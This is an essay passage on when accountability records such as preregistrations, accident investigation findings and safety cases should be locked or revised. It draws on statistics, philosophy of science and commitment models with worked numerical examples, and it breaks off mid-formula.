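# Locked records and revised judgments: when fixing an accountability record helps oversight and when it preserves error

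## What an accountability record fixes, and what it means to revise one

An accountability record is a dated document that others can use to check what a person or organisation planned, promised, did or concluded. Examples include a research plan that a psychologist files before running an experiment, an air safety board's published finding on the probable cause of a crash, and a company's written explanation of why it considers a reactor or an AI model safe enough to switch on. New evidence can later show that the plan rests on a bad assumption or that the conclusion is false. The error stays in force if nobody may revise the document, but an author who may revise it at will can also remove whatever has become embarrassing.

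Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives a fairly standard definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information does not by itself meet this definition, because no particular body has to examine it. The forum usually examines conduct after the fact, so it depends on records made earlier.

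Bovens traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping, and to the count of possessions that William I demanded from English property holders in 1085. But he also lists learning among the purposes of accountability, alongside democratic control and preventing abuse of power. Officials who have to face information about their own past policy have a reason to look for better ways of working. To control an actor, the forum needs the words that the actor wrote at the time, whereas learning requires the best account available today.

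### Facts, findings and prior commitments

Accountability records mix facts, findings and prior commitments. A fact might be that the engine stopped at 14:10 or that forty people took part in the trial. Findings are judgments about an event, such as what caused it, how severe it was or who was at fault. Prior commitments are statements, made before anyone knows the outcome, of what someone will do or what will count as success or failure.

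Revising a record of what happened is different from revising a list of what should happen. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), the philosopher John Searle borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops with a list from his wife: beans, butter, bacon, bread. A detective follows him and writes down everything he takes, and at the exit the two lists are identical. If the man actually took pork chops instead of bacon, the detective can correct his list by replacing "bacon" with "pork chops". The shopper can't fix his mistake by changing his list. Searle calls this a difference in direction of fit, because the detective has to make his words match the world, while the shopper has to make the world match the words.

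A statement of fact works like the detective's list, and a prior commitment works like the shopper's. Rewriting a commitment after the event hides the difference between what the plan said and what the person did, without correcting anything. The shopper may have had an excellent reason for departing from his list, such as the shop running out of bacon. But that reason belongs beside the list, and his wife can weigh it only if bacon is still on the list.

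Findings are harder to classify. Searle points out that umpires and judges make claims that are true or false ("you are out", "you are guilty") and also settle the matter by making them. If the umpire's call survives appeal, the runner is out for baseball purposes, whatever happened at the base. Institutions need such rulings because the argument has to stop before they can take the next step, such as retiring the side or sending a prisoner to jail. The stated cause of an accident is a little like such a ruling, since airlines, manufacturers and regulators act on it. A finding can therefore be as mistaken as a detective's note, but people rely on it as they would on a ruling, so overturning it also disturbs what they have done in the meantime.

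Some bodies keep facts and findings in separate documents. After a 2006 plane crash in Indiana killed the pilot and four passengers, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued a Factual Report and a Probable Cause Report. Together, the reports identified the pilot as the most likely cause, as Judge Griffith recounted in the 2015 appeal court opinion *Joshi v. NTSB*. The pilot's father petitioned the Board to reconsider. Separate reports let a reader accept the facts about the weather and the wreckage but still dispute the cause.

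### Fixing the text and fixing the judgment

The wording of a record can stay fixed while the judgment in it changes. In a locked record, the original judgment stands whatever anyone learns later. An amended record keeps its original text readable and adds dated changes with the reasons for them. Readers of either can see what the author first wrote, but only readers of a locked record must still treat the first judgment as valid.

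Suppose a doctor records a diagnosis in a patient's file and later finds it was wrong. The ICO's *Your right to get your data corrected*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, advises that the file should probably contain both the first diagnosis and the final one, because together they give an accurate account of the treatment. Although the first diagnosis was wrong, the entry accurately records what the doctor concluded that day. NHS England's *Amending patient and service user records* adds a practical reason for keeping the entry, since other staff may have acted on it and may one day have to justify what they did.

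Three operations go by the name of "changing" a record, and they have very different consequences for a forum:

- Erasing removes the text. ISO (2016), the international standard for records management, defines the full version of this, destruction, as elimination "beyond any possible reconstruction".
- Overwriting puts new text where the old text stood, so that a reader sees only the new.
- Amending adds the new text and leaves the old legible. On a paper file, NHS England wants a single line through the error, the writer's initials, the correct information and a full explanation of the change.

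The general standards favour amending records. ISO requires a record to be complete and unaltered, but lets authorised people annotate it, add to it and even delete from it, provided every change is visible and traceable. The eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, which covers electronic records under US food and drug law, requires a time-stamped audit trail and forbids changes that "obscure previously recorded information".

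Overwriting is probably the most harmful of the three to oversight, since an erased page at least leaves a gap. Scientific journals do it more often than their policies suggest. *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (2024) lists 131 articles, published between 2005 and 2024, that changed after publication without a correction notice. The researchers found these cases themselves or took them from a public database and social media. The list shows that the practice exists across several publishers and fields, but not how common it is, because a well-executed silent change leaves almost no trace.

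Software somewhat blurs the line between amending a record and overwriting it. If a hospital system logs every keystroke, an auditor can see the earlier text, but a nurse who opens the file may see only the latest entry. Accountability depends on whether the forum passing judgement can read the old text and knows it is there.

### Preregistrations, accident reports and safety cases

A preregistration is a time-stamped plan of a study's hypotheses and analyses, which researchers file before seeing the data. Reviewers and readers later use it to tell the planned analyses from those the team thought of afterwards. *Update your preregistration*, guidance from the psychology repository PsychArchives, treats the filed plan as immutable. Researchers who have not yet had access to the data may file a new version with its own time stamp, and the previous version remains. Once they have access, they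 report departures from the plan when they submit the paper. The registration platform OSF asks researchers to describe each change, the reason for it and its likely impact on the study, according to its help page *Introduction to Updating (Registrations)*. In one of the page's example updates, researchers replace the planned statistical test because the collected data did not meet its assumptions. Under PsychArchives' timing rule, they would report that change as a departure instead of filing a new version. A contributor to the registration with administrator rights approves the update on OSF, and readers have to judge whether the reason is good.

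An accident report comes from an official investigation authority, normally that of the country where the accident happened. The 2010 edition of ICAO's *Annex 13*, the international standard for these investigations, requires the authority to be independent and to keep its work separate from any proceedings over blame or liability. Regulators, airlines and manufacturers read the report to learn what they should change. According to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a preliminary report with factual information follows within 30 days, and the final report should come within 12 months. If significant new evidence turns up later, the investigating state must reopen the case.

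Under the US NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Transportation* (2015), the Board "never officially closes an investigation", but changing a finding is hard. Someone with a direct interest has to petition with new evidence or a detailed showing that the finding is erroneous, and the Board will not consider a petition that repeats positions already put to it. The other parties have 90 days to comment. The Board then decides whether to revise its own work, and in the Joshi case the court held that it had no jurisdiction to review either the reports or the Board's refusal to reconsider. The Board does sometimes amend a report, as it did for the 1991 crash of United Airlines Flight 585, when it named a cause that its first report had left open.

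A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method spread in industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s shook confidence in compliance with design rules. In the usual sequence, as described in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator uses it to decide whether the system may go ahead. The paper's sketch of a case for an AI model contains all three kinds of content. The test results are facts, "safe enough" is a finding, and the statement that an AI assistant will monitor use and flag suspected violations to staff is a prior commitment. The sketch also builds in revision through an expiry condition. It allows for a set amount of later improvement in the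 model's capabilities, beyond which the case no longer covers the system and the developer must prepare a new one.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers is the easiest way to see how much depends on who may change a finding and on what grounds. Suppose an investigating body has issued 100 findings, of which 20 are wrong and 80 are sound.

Suppose a record contains 100 findings, of which 20 are wrong. If the record is locked, all 20 stay wrong. If anyone with an interest can get a finding changed, 18 of the 20 are corrected, because the people harmed by errors are eager to fix them. But interested parties also overturn 30% of the 80 sound findings, or 24. With the 2 uncorrected errors, the record now has 26 wrong findings, more than it started with. A slower, stricter process that requires published reasons and an independent review for every change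 corrects only 14 of the errors, but it overturns only 5% of the sound findings, or 4. With the 6 uncorrected errors, that leaves 10 wrong findings.

| Rule for revision | Wrong findings corrected (of 20) | Sound findings overturned (of 80) | Wrong findings at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Free revision | 18 | 24 | 26 |
| Published reasons and independent review | 14 | 4 | 10 |

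The correction rate is the share of mistaken findings that later review corrects, here 90% under free revision and 70% under independent review. The wrongful reversal rate is the share of sound findings that later review overturns, here 30% under free revision and 5% under independent review. Free revision corrects the most errors but still gives the worst result, because sound findings outnumber mistaken ones four to one, so it overturns more sound findings than it corrects mistaken ones.

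If *w* is the wrongful reversal rate, free revision leaves 2 + 80*w* wrong findings, compared with 20 under locking and 10 under independent review. Free revision therefore beats locking only if *w* is below 18/80, or 22.5%, and beats independent review only if *w* is below 8/80, or 10%.

More generally, let *e* be the share of first findings that are wrong and *c* the correction rate. Revision then beats locking when

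*w* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

The fraction on the right makes the result very sensitive to how accurate the first findings were. If only 5 of the 100 findings are wrong at the start, and the correction and reversal rates stay the same as in the example, independent review leaves 1.5 errors uncorrected and creates 4.75 new ones. That is 6.25 errors on average, compared with 5 in the locked record. At these rates, independent review leaves fewer errors than locking only if more than one in 15 first findings is wrong, and free revision does so only if more than one in four is wrong. If 60 of the 100 are wrong, free revision leaves fewer errors (18) than independent review (20).

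The example assumes that all errors do equal harm, which they rarely do. If overturning a sound finding does twice as much harm as leaving a wrong one in place, the break-even rate for free revision against locking halves to 11.25%. If the uncorrected error is an unrecognised design fault in an aircraft that is still flying, leaving it in place does more harm than overturning a sound finding. The example also assumes that review costs nothing. Independent review results in ten fewer errors than locking, so it is worth paying for only if the expense is less than the harm those errors would do. Finally, the example assumes that the share of wrong first findings is the same under every rule, although investigators who know that a finding is permanent may well take more care over it or word it more vaguely.

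For findings, the dispute about revising accountability records therefore depends on three quantities: how often first findings are wrong, the correction rate and the wrongful reversal rate. People who want records locked and people who want them open can agree on the arithmetic and still assume different values for these quantities. The values are hard to measure because counting wrong findings requires a better judgment than the first one. Usually the only candidate is a later review, whose reviewers will regard each reversal they make as a correction.

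## The case for holding people to what they wrote in advance

Correction and reversal rates apply to findings, but the worry with prior commitments is that an author can make a choice after seeing the outcome and never disclose it. Supporters of binding commitments usually use statistical tests as their example, because they can calculate how much harm a hidden choice does there.

### Undisclosed choice among analyses

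A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, normally that there is no effect. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if that hypothesis is true. Researchers conventionally report an effect when the p-value is below 5%, so when there is no effect, a single test gives a false positive 5% of the time.

Suppose a team runs five independent tests and none of the effects is real. The chance that all five correctly come out negative is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the chance of at least one false positive is 22.6%. With twenty tests it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the team publishes only the test that worked, readers see what looks like a 5% risk of error and have no way of discovering the other nineteen. (Tests on the same people usually overlap, which changes the figures. For five tests the true risk can lie anywhere between 5% and 25%.)

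Running five tests does no harm if readers know about all five. The team can require a p-value below 1% for each test, which brings the overall risk of a false positive back down to 4.9%. A plan filed in advance gives readers the number of tests, which they need for this correction.

The plan also covers a case that a list of completed tests would miss. A researcher gets a p-value of 0.08 from a test that looks for an effect in either direction. She switches to a test that looks only in the direction the data point, and the p-value halves to 0.04. Anyone who would switch whenever it helped has a false positive rate of 10%. A reader without the plan could spot this only by knowing what she would have done with different data. She may not know herself, because hindsight bias can make her believe she intended to use the second test all along.

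*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the researcher's choices. The experiment tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of it, varying the model family, the wording of the instructions, the treatment of outliers and several other features. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked versions that showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, and could have presented three models with matching results as a robustness check. This is an extreme case, because another run with a language model takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas recruiting people is slow and expensive. But once the data are in, reanalysing them takes little time or money in any field.

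Brian Nosek and colleagues argued in *The preregistration revolution* (2018) for public plans as a remedy, and Vaccaro wants to extend the practice to experiments on AI systems. Under the proposed template, researchers would also report their history of pilot testing, which ordinary plans often leave out. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts and then registered the one that gave the expected pattern has still kept to the plan, because the search took place before the plan was time-stamped.

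### Severity

In the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account, a hidden search makes a test less severe. A claim passes a severe test if it would probably have failed that test had it been false. Suppose a team reports that a drug lowers blood pressure, with a p-value just under 5%. The blood pressure readings could be identical whether the team ran one planned test or searched many outcomes, but the severity would differ. If the team planned only this test and the drug is useless, the claim would have failed 95% of the time. If the team looked at twenty independent outcomes and would have published any that reached 5%, it would have found nothing to publish only 36% of the time with a useless drug.

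Mayo defends prior plans on two grounds in an August 2026 post, *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*. The socio-epistemological rationale draws on the methodologist Daniel Lakens and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that a preregistration lets other scientists evaluate how severely a study tested its claim. On this view, a test's severity is no use to readers who cannot check it, so institutions have to make it checkable. The logical rationale is that a selective search changes the test's error probabilities, so its original guarantee no longer holds.

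If severity is what matters, a plan is only a means to it, and some unplanned claims pass severe tests. Mayo gives the example of searching a DNA database for a match with a sample from a crime scene. Nobody named the suspect in advance, and the same data are used to identify the suspect and as evidence against them. The match is still good evidence provided false matches are extremely rare, and the larger the database, the rarer they must be. In a database of a million innocent people, a false-match rate of one in a billion gives about a 0.1% chance of wrongly accusing someone. At a rate of one in a million, the chance is 63%, and the search has the same defect as the twenty outcomes.

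Mayo also cites the 1919 eclipse expeditions, which tested Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight. One set of photographs, from Sobral in Brazil, seemed to contradict the prediction. The astronomers used the same blurred photographs to work out that the sun's heat had distorted a mirror, and they discarded the result. Mayo considers this a legitimate second use of the data, but it is more disputed than the DNA match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports an objection from Robert Hudson, who found historical grounds for doubting that the astronomers had shown the photographs to be unreliable. Mayo replied that the photographs were suspect enough to justify leaving them out. Whoever is right, an outsider would need both the discarded result and the reason for discarding it to hold the astronomers to account.

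The definition of severity has drawn criticism. In the drug example, the blood pressure claim alone had only a 5% chance of passing if it were false, while the 64% is the chance that the whole procedure produces some false claim. The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober objected that Mayo uses one version of the definition for some cases and another for others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she answered that both express a single idea. In the 2026 post, Mayo writes that a dredged result is bad evidence because the researcher has done a poor job, in that particular case, of telling a real effect from a spurious one.

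A deeper disagreement is over whether error probabilities matter at all once the data are in. According to the likelihood principle, which many Bayesians accept, the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable those data are under the rival hypotheses. A researcher who tests after every few participants and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 5% can always reject a true null hypothesis if she carries on long enough. Yet under the likelihood principle, her final data provide the same evidence as if she had planned that sample size from the start. Mayo sees a tension between calling for preregistration and using measures of evidence that are unaffected by the plan. The statistician Richard Royall, whom she quotes, answers that error probabilities are relevant when planning a study but not when interpreting it.

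Mayo and Bayesians probably disagree less about accountability records than their debate suggests. If a team leaves nineteen outcomes unreported, those are missing data, and a Bayesian wants to see them as much as Mayo does, so both can use a dated list of what the team planned to measure. They still disagree about whether a departure from the plan, such as stopping early, weakens the result when the team fully discloses it. Mayo thinks it does, and a Bayesian thinks the result is unaffected.

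### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers had been arguing about a version of this question since the nineteenth century. Does evidence support a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theorist already knew the evidence and built the theory to fit it? John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions mainly impressed the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that the "peculiar virtue of prediction or predesignation is altogether imaginary". On his account, people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some independent reason for it, and the extra support comes from that reason rather than from the timing.

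Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a more specific reason why the date matters. A sufficiently flexible curve can overfit, which means it follows the noise in the data as well as the pattern, and so matches the old data closely but predicts new data poorly. One remedy is a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which takes the logarithm of the probability of the data under the best-fitting curve of a given type and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. If a straight line with two parameters has a log-probability of −20 and a wavy curve with seven parameters has −17, the wavy curve fits better. But the line scores −22 against the curve's −24, so it should predict new data better.

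Hitchcock and Sober compare two invented scientists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Penny Predictor builds her theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator has all the data before she starts. If Penny had overfitted her part of the data, her theory would probably have failed to predict the rest, so her success is evidence that she did not overfit. Annie's good fit is not evidence of this, because an overfitted theory would fit her data just as well.

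The argument fails when the reader already has the information that the prediction would have supplied. If Penny, who predicts new data, and Annie, who fits her theory to data she already has, propose the same theory, Penny's has no better prospects than Annie's. If their theories differ but the reader can calculate both Akaike scores, the scores are enough to compare them, and knowing which theory was fitted to the data afterward adds nothing. Fitting a theory to known data is also not a fault when the method guards against overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often real science resembles each case.

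This makes the advance date a substitute for inspecting someone's method, and Keynes could accept that much. A forum that has a company's data, code and candidate models needs the date less than one that has only a press release. Even then, some of the work may stay hidden, because an Akaike score reflects the number of parameters in the model Annie published but not the forty models she tried and dropped.

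The value of recording predictions in advance also helps explain why backdating is such a serious offence. In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus (2013) discuss a scientist who announces, as a prediction, results she already has. Most people feel that the deception damages her results as well as her character. Douglas and Magnus argue that a natural explanation is that she is claiming more support for her theory than accommodating known data gives it.

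### Binding a later self

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) examines how tightly a commitment should bind a person who is deciding how much to save. It divides this person into an earlier self, who sets the rules, and a later self, who spends the money. The later self will learn how urgently she needs the money, which nobody else can observe, but she will also be tempted to spend too much.

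She spends *c* now and saves *k*, and *θ* measures her need. *U* and *W* are her satisfaction from spending now and from spending the savings later. The earlier self wants to maximise *θU(c)* + *W(k)*, and the later self maximises *θU(c)* + *βW(k)*, where *β* is below 1. They agree about the need and disagree only about how much the future counts. If an outsider could verify *θ*, the earlier self could make the plan depend on it ("spend more if the roof leaks"), and the problem would disappear. Because only she knows *θ*, leaving her free to choose lets her spend more when she is tempted as well as when the roof leaks.

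Under a fairly broad condition, the best rule is to require a minimum level of savings and allow complete freedom above it. This is because a tempted person with need *θ* spends exactly as the earlier self would with the larger need *θ*/*β*. If *β* is 0.8 and the greatest possible need is 1.5, anyone whose need exceeds 1.2 spends as the earlier self would with a need above 1.5, which is impossible, so the earlier self gains nothing by leaving the choice open. Below that range, high spending may reflect a real need, so freedom has some value.

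To illustrate the rule's drawback with invented numbers, suppose there is 100 to divide between spending and saving, needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and both *U* and *W* are logarithmic, so that each extra unit of money matters less than the one before. The best floor on savings is 44.4, which caps spending at 55.6.

| Need (*θ*) | Spending the earlier self would want | Spending with no rule | Spending under the floor |
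|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| 1.0 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 1.25 | 55.6 | 61.0 | 55.6 |
| 1.5 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 55.6 |

The savings floor binds in half of all cases. It allows some overspending when the need is small, and when the need is greatest it makes the person spend less than even her prudent earlier self would have approved. The best floor rises as temptation grows, reaching 48.3 when *β* is 0.6. When *β* is 0.5 or below, the best rule fixes savings at 50 and leaves no choice. Full commitment is therefore best only when the later self's judgment is badly skewed.

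Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a government that knows more than its citizens about the value of public services but is inclined to overspend. In this case, a spending cap replaces the savings floor. A simple floor or cap is the best rule only if the probability of a need does not drop too sharply as its size increases. Otherwise a more complicated rule does better, such as one that also forbids some intermediate amounts.

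Two of the paper's more general results later needed correction. Ambrus and Egorov show in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* that the best contract can involve "money burning", the deliberate waste of resources, even when the need is at its highest. The contract can let a person have more now if she gives something up, which someone who is merely tempted is less willing to do than someone in real need. A plan could likewise allow departures on the condition that the person gives something up, instead of forbidding them.

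### Binding an analyst who can hide results

A consistent researcher working only for herself would not need a pre-analysis plan, since she has no reason to cheat herself. *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) therefore considers two parties. An analyst, such as a drug company, wants to reject the null hypothesis that the drug does nothing. A decision-maker, such as a regulator, wants a test with a false positive rate of no more than 5%. Only the analyst knows which experiments exist. The analyst cannot falsify a result but can leave one out and claim that the experiment never took place.

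Kasy and Spiess's example has two possible trial sites, with a 90% and a 50% chance of yielding a result. Each result is a score that exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time if the drug is useless. If both sites report, the proper test adds the scores and divides by √2. With scores of 1.8 and 0.2, the combined score is 1.41, which is below 1.645, so the drug fails. If the company reports only the first site, the regulator sees 1.8 and the drug passes. When both results exist, letting the company choose which to report raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 11%. With ten possible sites, Kasy and Spiess find that a regulator who takes the reports at face value approves a useless drug about half the time.

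The regulator could refuse approval unless it receives results from every site. That would stop the cheating, but two sites both produce results only 45% of the time, and with ten sites the regulator would approve even an effective drug less than 5% of the time. With two sites, the regulator could instead base its decision only on the more dependable one and ignore any result from the other.

A plan does better than any of these. Before seeing results, the company states which sites will produce data, and the regulator applies the most powerful valid test to exactly those sites. If a result from one of them is missing from the final report, the drug fails. More generally, the best arrangement is for the analyst to choose any test that keeps to the 5% limit and for the decision-maker to carry it out, assuming the worst about anything unreported. The analyst chooses the test because they know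 more about which experiments are feasible and which effects are likely, but they can't choose afterward what to report, because the two parties' interests conflict there.

Kasy and Spiess also prove that without a message sent before the data arrive, the regulator cannot use the analyst's private expertise. The analyst could otherwise wait for the results and claim whatever expertise suits them. So in this model the plan gives the analyst more influence than she would have without it. If she and the regulator want the same thing, the timing does not matter and she can explain everything afterwards.

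The model leaves out fabrication. It also assumes that both sides can list every possible statistic in advance, so nobody discovers halfway through that the agreed test was a poor one.

### What supporters concede

Plans do run into surprises. Halac and Yared extend the savings model to governments facing shocks that persist from year to year. They start from the observation that a fiscal constitution cannot prescribe a policy for every contingency. Likewise, a longer research plan can cover more contingencies but not all of them.

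Binding plans also make some true discoveries harder to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. It found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons, chance alone would probably have produced some. Under Mayo's standard, none of them counts as severely tested. One of them may still be real, but establishing that would take a new study with different children.

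Filing a plan doesn't prove that a study is good. A team can preregister a bad measure and follow the plan exactly, and a hurried reader may take the registration as a sign that the study is sound.

Researchers probably find it hardest to report an analysis they now think is inferior. Suppose a team planned to compare average recovery times, but one patient took ten times as long to recover as anybody else. The median would now be the more sensible measure. Supporters would have the team report the planned averages anyway, then add the medians as a departure from the plan and explain the reason. Labelling the medians a departure warns readers to be wary of the better analysis. If the team would have switched to medians whichever treatment the medians favoured, the switch did not raise the false positive rate and the warning is undeserved. But outsiders can't know whether the team would have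 done so, and the team may not know either.

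## The case for allowing departures from the record

Some supporters of preregistration think the team that switched from averages to medians may have given readers no reason to be wary. They want the original plan to stay readable and each change to be dated and explained, and they leave readers to work out how the change affected the result. Other critics go further and regard the plan as irrelevant. They think readers should ask whether medians are a good way to compare recovery times, regardless of what the team first intended.

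### Good reasons to depart from a plan

Lakens defends preregistration, but his paper *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) lists five situations that may call for a departure: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, violations of untested assumptions, and the falsification of auxiliary hypotheses. In each, researchers should consider how severe the test is separately from how valid the inference is (roughly, whether the conclusion follows from the data). A departure can make an inference more valid while making the test either more or less severe.

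*Loss avoidance during social interactions* (2025) reports an unforeseen event in its second experiment, when the researchers realised that one participant had already taken part in the first. Their plan allowed them to exclude people who gave too many late or invalid responses, but it had no rule about repeat participants. They excluded the person anyway, disclosed the exclusion, and added a rule about repeat participants to the plan for their third experiment. Someone who already knows the task may behave differently, so the exclusion probably made the result more valid. It reduced the test's severity only slightly, because a rule about repeat participants gives a team almost no scope to pick the results it likes.

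Correcting an error in a plan can be just as harmless. Suppose a team means to discard every response faster than 200 milliseconds, because nobody can read a question and answer it in that time, but the plan mistakenly says "slower". Following the plan as written would discard nearly all the genuine answers. Only "faster" makes sense, so correcting the word gives the team no real choice to exploit.

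Missing information is a bigger problem. A plan may promise to remove outliers without defining them, so the team has to pick a cut-off, such as 2, 2.5 or 3 standard deviations from the average. If it tries all three and keeps the most favourable result, the test becomes less severe. Three independent tests would give a false positive rate of 14%. The true rate would be lower because the three cut-offs are applied to the same people and overlap heavily, but readers would struggle to tell how much lower unless the team reported all three results.

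A violated assumption can push severity in either direction. Student's t-test compares the averages of two groups and assumes that individual values are equally spread out in both, while Welch's t-test doesn't need that assumption. Suppose a treatment does nothing, 20 people receive it and 80 do not, and values in the smaller group are twice as spread out. Student's test then gives a false positive about 18% of the time, and switching to Welch's lowers the rate to about 5%, which makes the test much more severe. If the larger group has twice the spread instead, Student's test gives a false positive only about 0.5% of the time, and switching to Welch's raises the rate to about 5%. The departure then makes the test less severe, but it is still an improvement because the planned test would have missed many real effects and its stated 5% false positive rate was wrong.

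An auxiliary hypothesis is an assumption that researchers need in order to test their main claim. A study of whether poor sleep harms memory might assume that wristbands measure sleep. If the team discovers that the wristbands count lying still as sleep, it can use the participants' sleep diaries instead, which may well be more accurate. The effect on severity depends on why the team checked. If it examined the wristbands before seeing any memory scores, the test is as severe as before. If it examined them only because the expected link had not appeared, the test is less severe because the hypothesis got a second chance to pass. With two independent measures, that would raise the false positive rate to nearly 10%.

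*The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* questions whether the usual plans give these assumptions enough room. It argues that a team can avoid every form of cherry-picking and still misjudge its theory, because a prediction may have failed due to a problem with the theory or with something like the wristbands. If the team had listed the wristbands as an assumption in its plan and said how it would check them, it would not have needed to depart from the plan later.

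### Dates, reasons and the original wording

The psychologists Emily Willroth and Olivia Atherton designed a template for reporting departures, which the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don’t Go According to Plan* describes. Researchers give the type of each departure, the reason for it and when it happened. They also set out the original plan, what they did instead and how the change may affect a reader's interpretation. A separate part of the table covers unregistered steps, which are decisions that the plan never addressed, such as the missing definition of an outlier. For the recovery times, an entry might look like this:

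| Entry | What the team might write |
|---|---|
| Type | Statistical analysis |
| Reason | One patient took ten times as long to recover as anybody else |
| Timing | After seeing the data |
| Original plan | Compare average recovery times |
| Departure | Compared median recovery times |
| Effect on interpretation | The medians differ significantly but the averages do not |

The timing and the last line matter most because they show that the team had seen the data when it made the change, and that the change turned a negative result into a positive one. A reader may still prefer the medians, but she will know that the positive result depends on them.

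The journal *Psychological Science* now strongly encourages authors to fill in the table. It used to give a badge to any preregistered article, however vague the plan, but has stopped. Authors must instead state which parts of a study they registered and whether they departed from the plan. Its editor-in-chief, Simine Vazire, told the Association that reviewers must look just as hard for hidden choices in unregistered studies. Otherwise researchers who register are punished for making their departures visible, while those who register nothing escape.

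Willroth and Atherton's survey of 34 journal editors suggests that authors face a fairly small penalty for reporting departures from their plans. The editors said that reported departures would not much change their view of a manuscript, but that departures discovered only during review would count against it. They also said that they personally checked only about 65% of the time whether authors had followed their plans. A table of departures saves an editor from comparing two long documents, but authors leave out a great many departures, and the table can't help an editor find those.

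A table that researchers fill in at the end also relies on them to remember what they changed and why. Registries can time-stamp changes as they happen, and PsychArchives also gives each new version of a plan a permanent identifier. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register randomised trials, keeps a log with "before" and "after" columns. One entry shows that a team had no public analysis plan in March 2024 but had one by January 2025, and that it had added a document labelled version 2. Readers can compare those dates with the dates the data came in.

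Suppose a trial will have 200 patients and the team changes its main test after seeing results from 50. If the change has a time stamp, the team can analyse the other 150 patients separately, as new data for the revised plan. Their results can test the hypothesis as severely as if the team had chosen the revised test from the start, though with fewer patients. If the team reports the change only at the end and gives no date, readers have to assume that results from any of the 200 patients may have influenced the choice.

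Disclosing a departure doesn't oblige anyone to rely on it. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (2025) retested a well-known claim that people can sense future events. The plan for its first study expressly ruled out exploratory analyses, but the researchers ran one. They reasoned that other scientists would almost certainly do the same because the raw data were public. They declared the departure and still based the study's conclusions only on the planned analysis.

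In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen and colleagues (2021) compared published psychology studies with their plans. They favoured flexibility because they considered it bad statistical judgement to stick strictly to a plan with methodological faults. But even with the plans, they found it hard to tell which decisions the researchers had made beforehand. Precise plans therefore matter more when departures are allowed, because nobody can identify a departure from a plan that permits almost anything.

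### Judging the argument on its merits

Rubin (2020), a psychologist, answers in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* that readers can do without the preregistered plan. Rubin distinguishes two kinds of openness. Historical transparency lets readers compare what researchers did with what they had planned. Contemporary transparency lets readers compare what researchers did with reasonable alternatives, planned or not. It requires researchers to give clear reasons for their hypotheses and methods, publish their data, materials and code, and run robustness analyses, which show whether the conclusion holds under other sensible choices.

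If a researcher registers Test A and then uses Test B, Rubin thinks readers should care about the case for Test B and not the reasons for changing. That case may include a comparison with Test A, but the comparison is the same whether or not the researcher intended to use Test A. In the recovery study, the team could publish its data, report the medians and the averages with and without the extreme patient, and argue that medians suit these data best. A statistician who accepted that argument would gain nothing from learning which analysis the team had thought of first.

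Rubin applies the same reasoning to hypotheses. Suppose a study finds that people's mood improved after they ate an apple a day for a week. After seeing this result, the researcher constructs a rationale from earlier evidence that vitamin C improves mood and that apples are rich in it. A reader can judge how plausible that evidence makes the hypothesis, then update on the new result, without knowing that the result inspired the hypothesis.

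One worry is that a clever researcher can construct a rationale for anything. If mood had fallen, the same researcher might have written about sugar. Rubin answers that rationales invented to fit a result tend to be incoherent, shallow or needlessly complicated, and that readers can see this. In support, Rubin cites the psychologists Aba Szollosi and Chris Donkin, who call the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research "misguided" in the title of their 2021 paper. Rubin also cites them for the point that a theory compatible with many different results is hard to test. If a theory of diet and mood permits both a rise and a fall, registering "a rise" in advance does not make the theory more precise.

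This is a good argument against registering arbitrary predictions from vague theories, but it is less convincing as evidence that readers will notice the vagueness. The apple paper doesn't mention the sugar explanation, so readers have to think of it themselves before they can see how little the theory ruled out. Experts in the field may think of it, but a journalist or a government official probably won't.

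### Popper's severity and Mayo's

Lakens and colleagues base their defence of preregistration on Karl Popper's philosophy, in which science advances by trying to refute its theories. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, objects that they have the wrong philosopher, because the severity that a plan helps readers to judge is Mayo's and not Popper's. Popper measured the severity of a test as

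*p*(*e* | *h* and *b*) / *p*(*e* | *b*),

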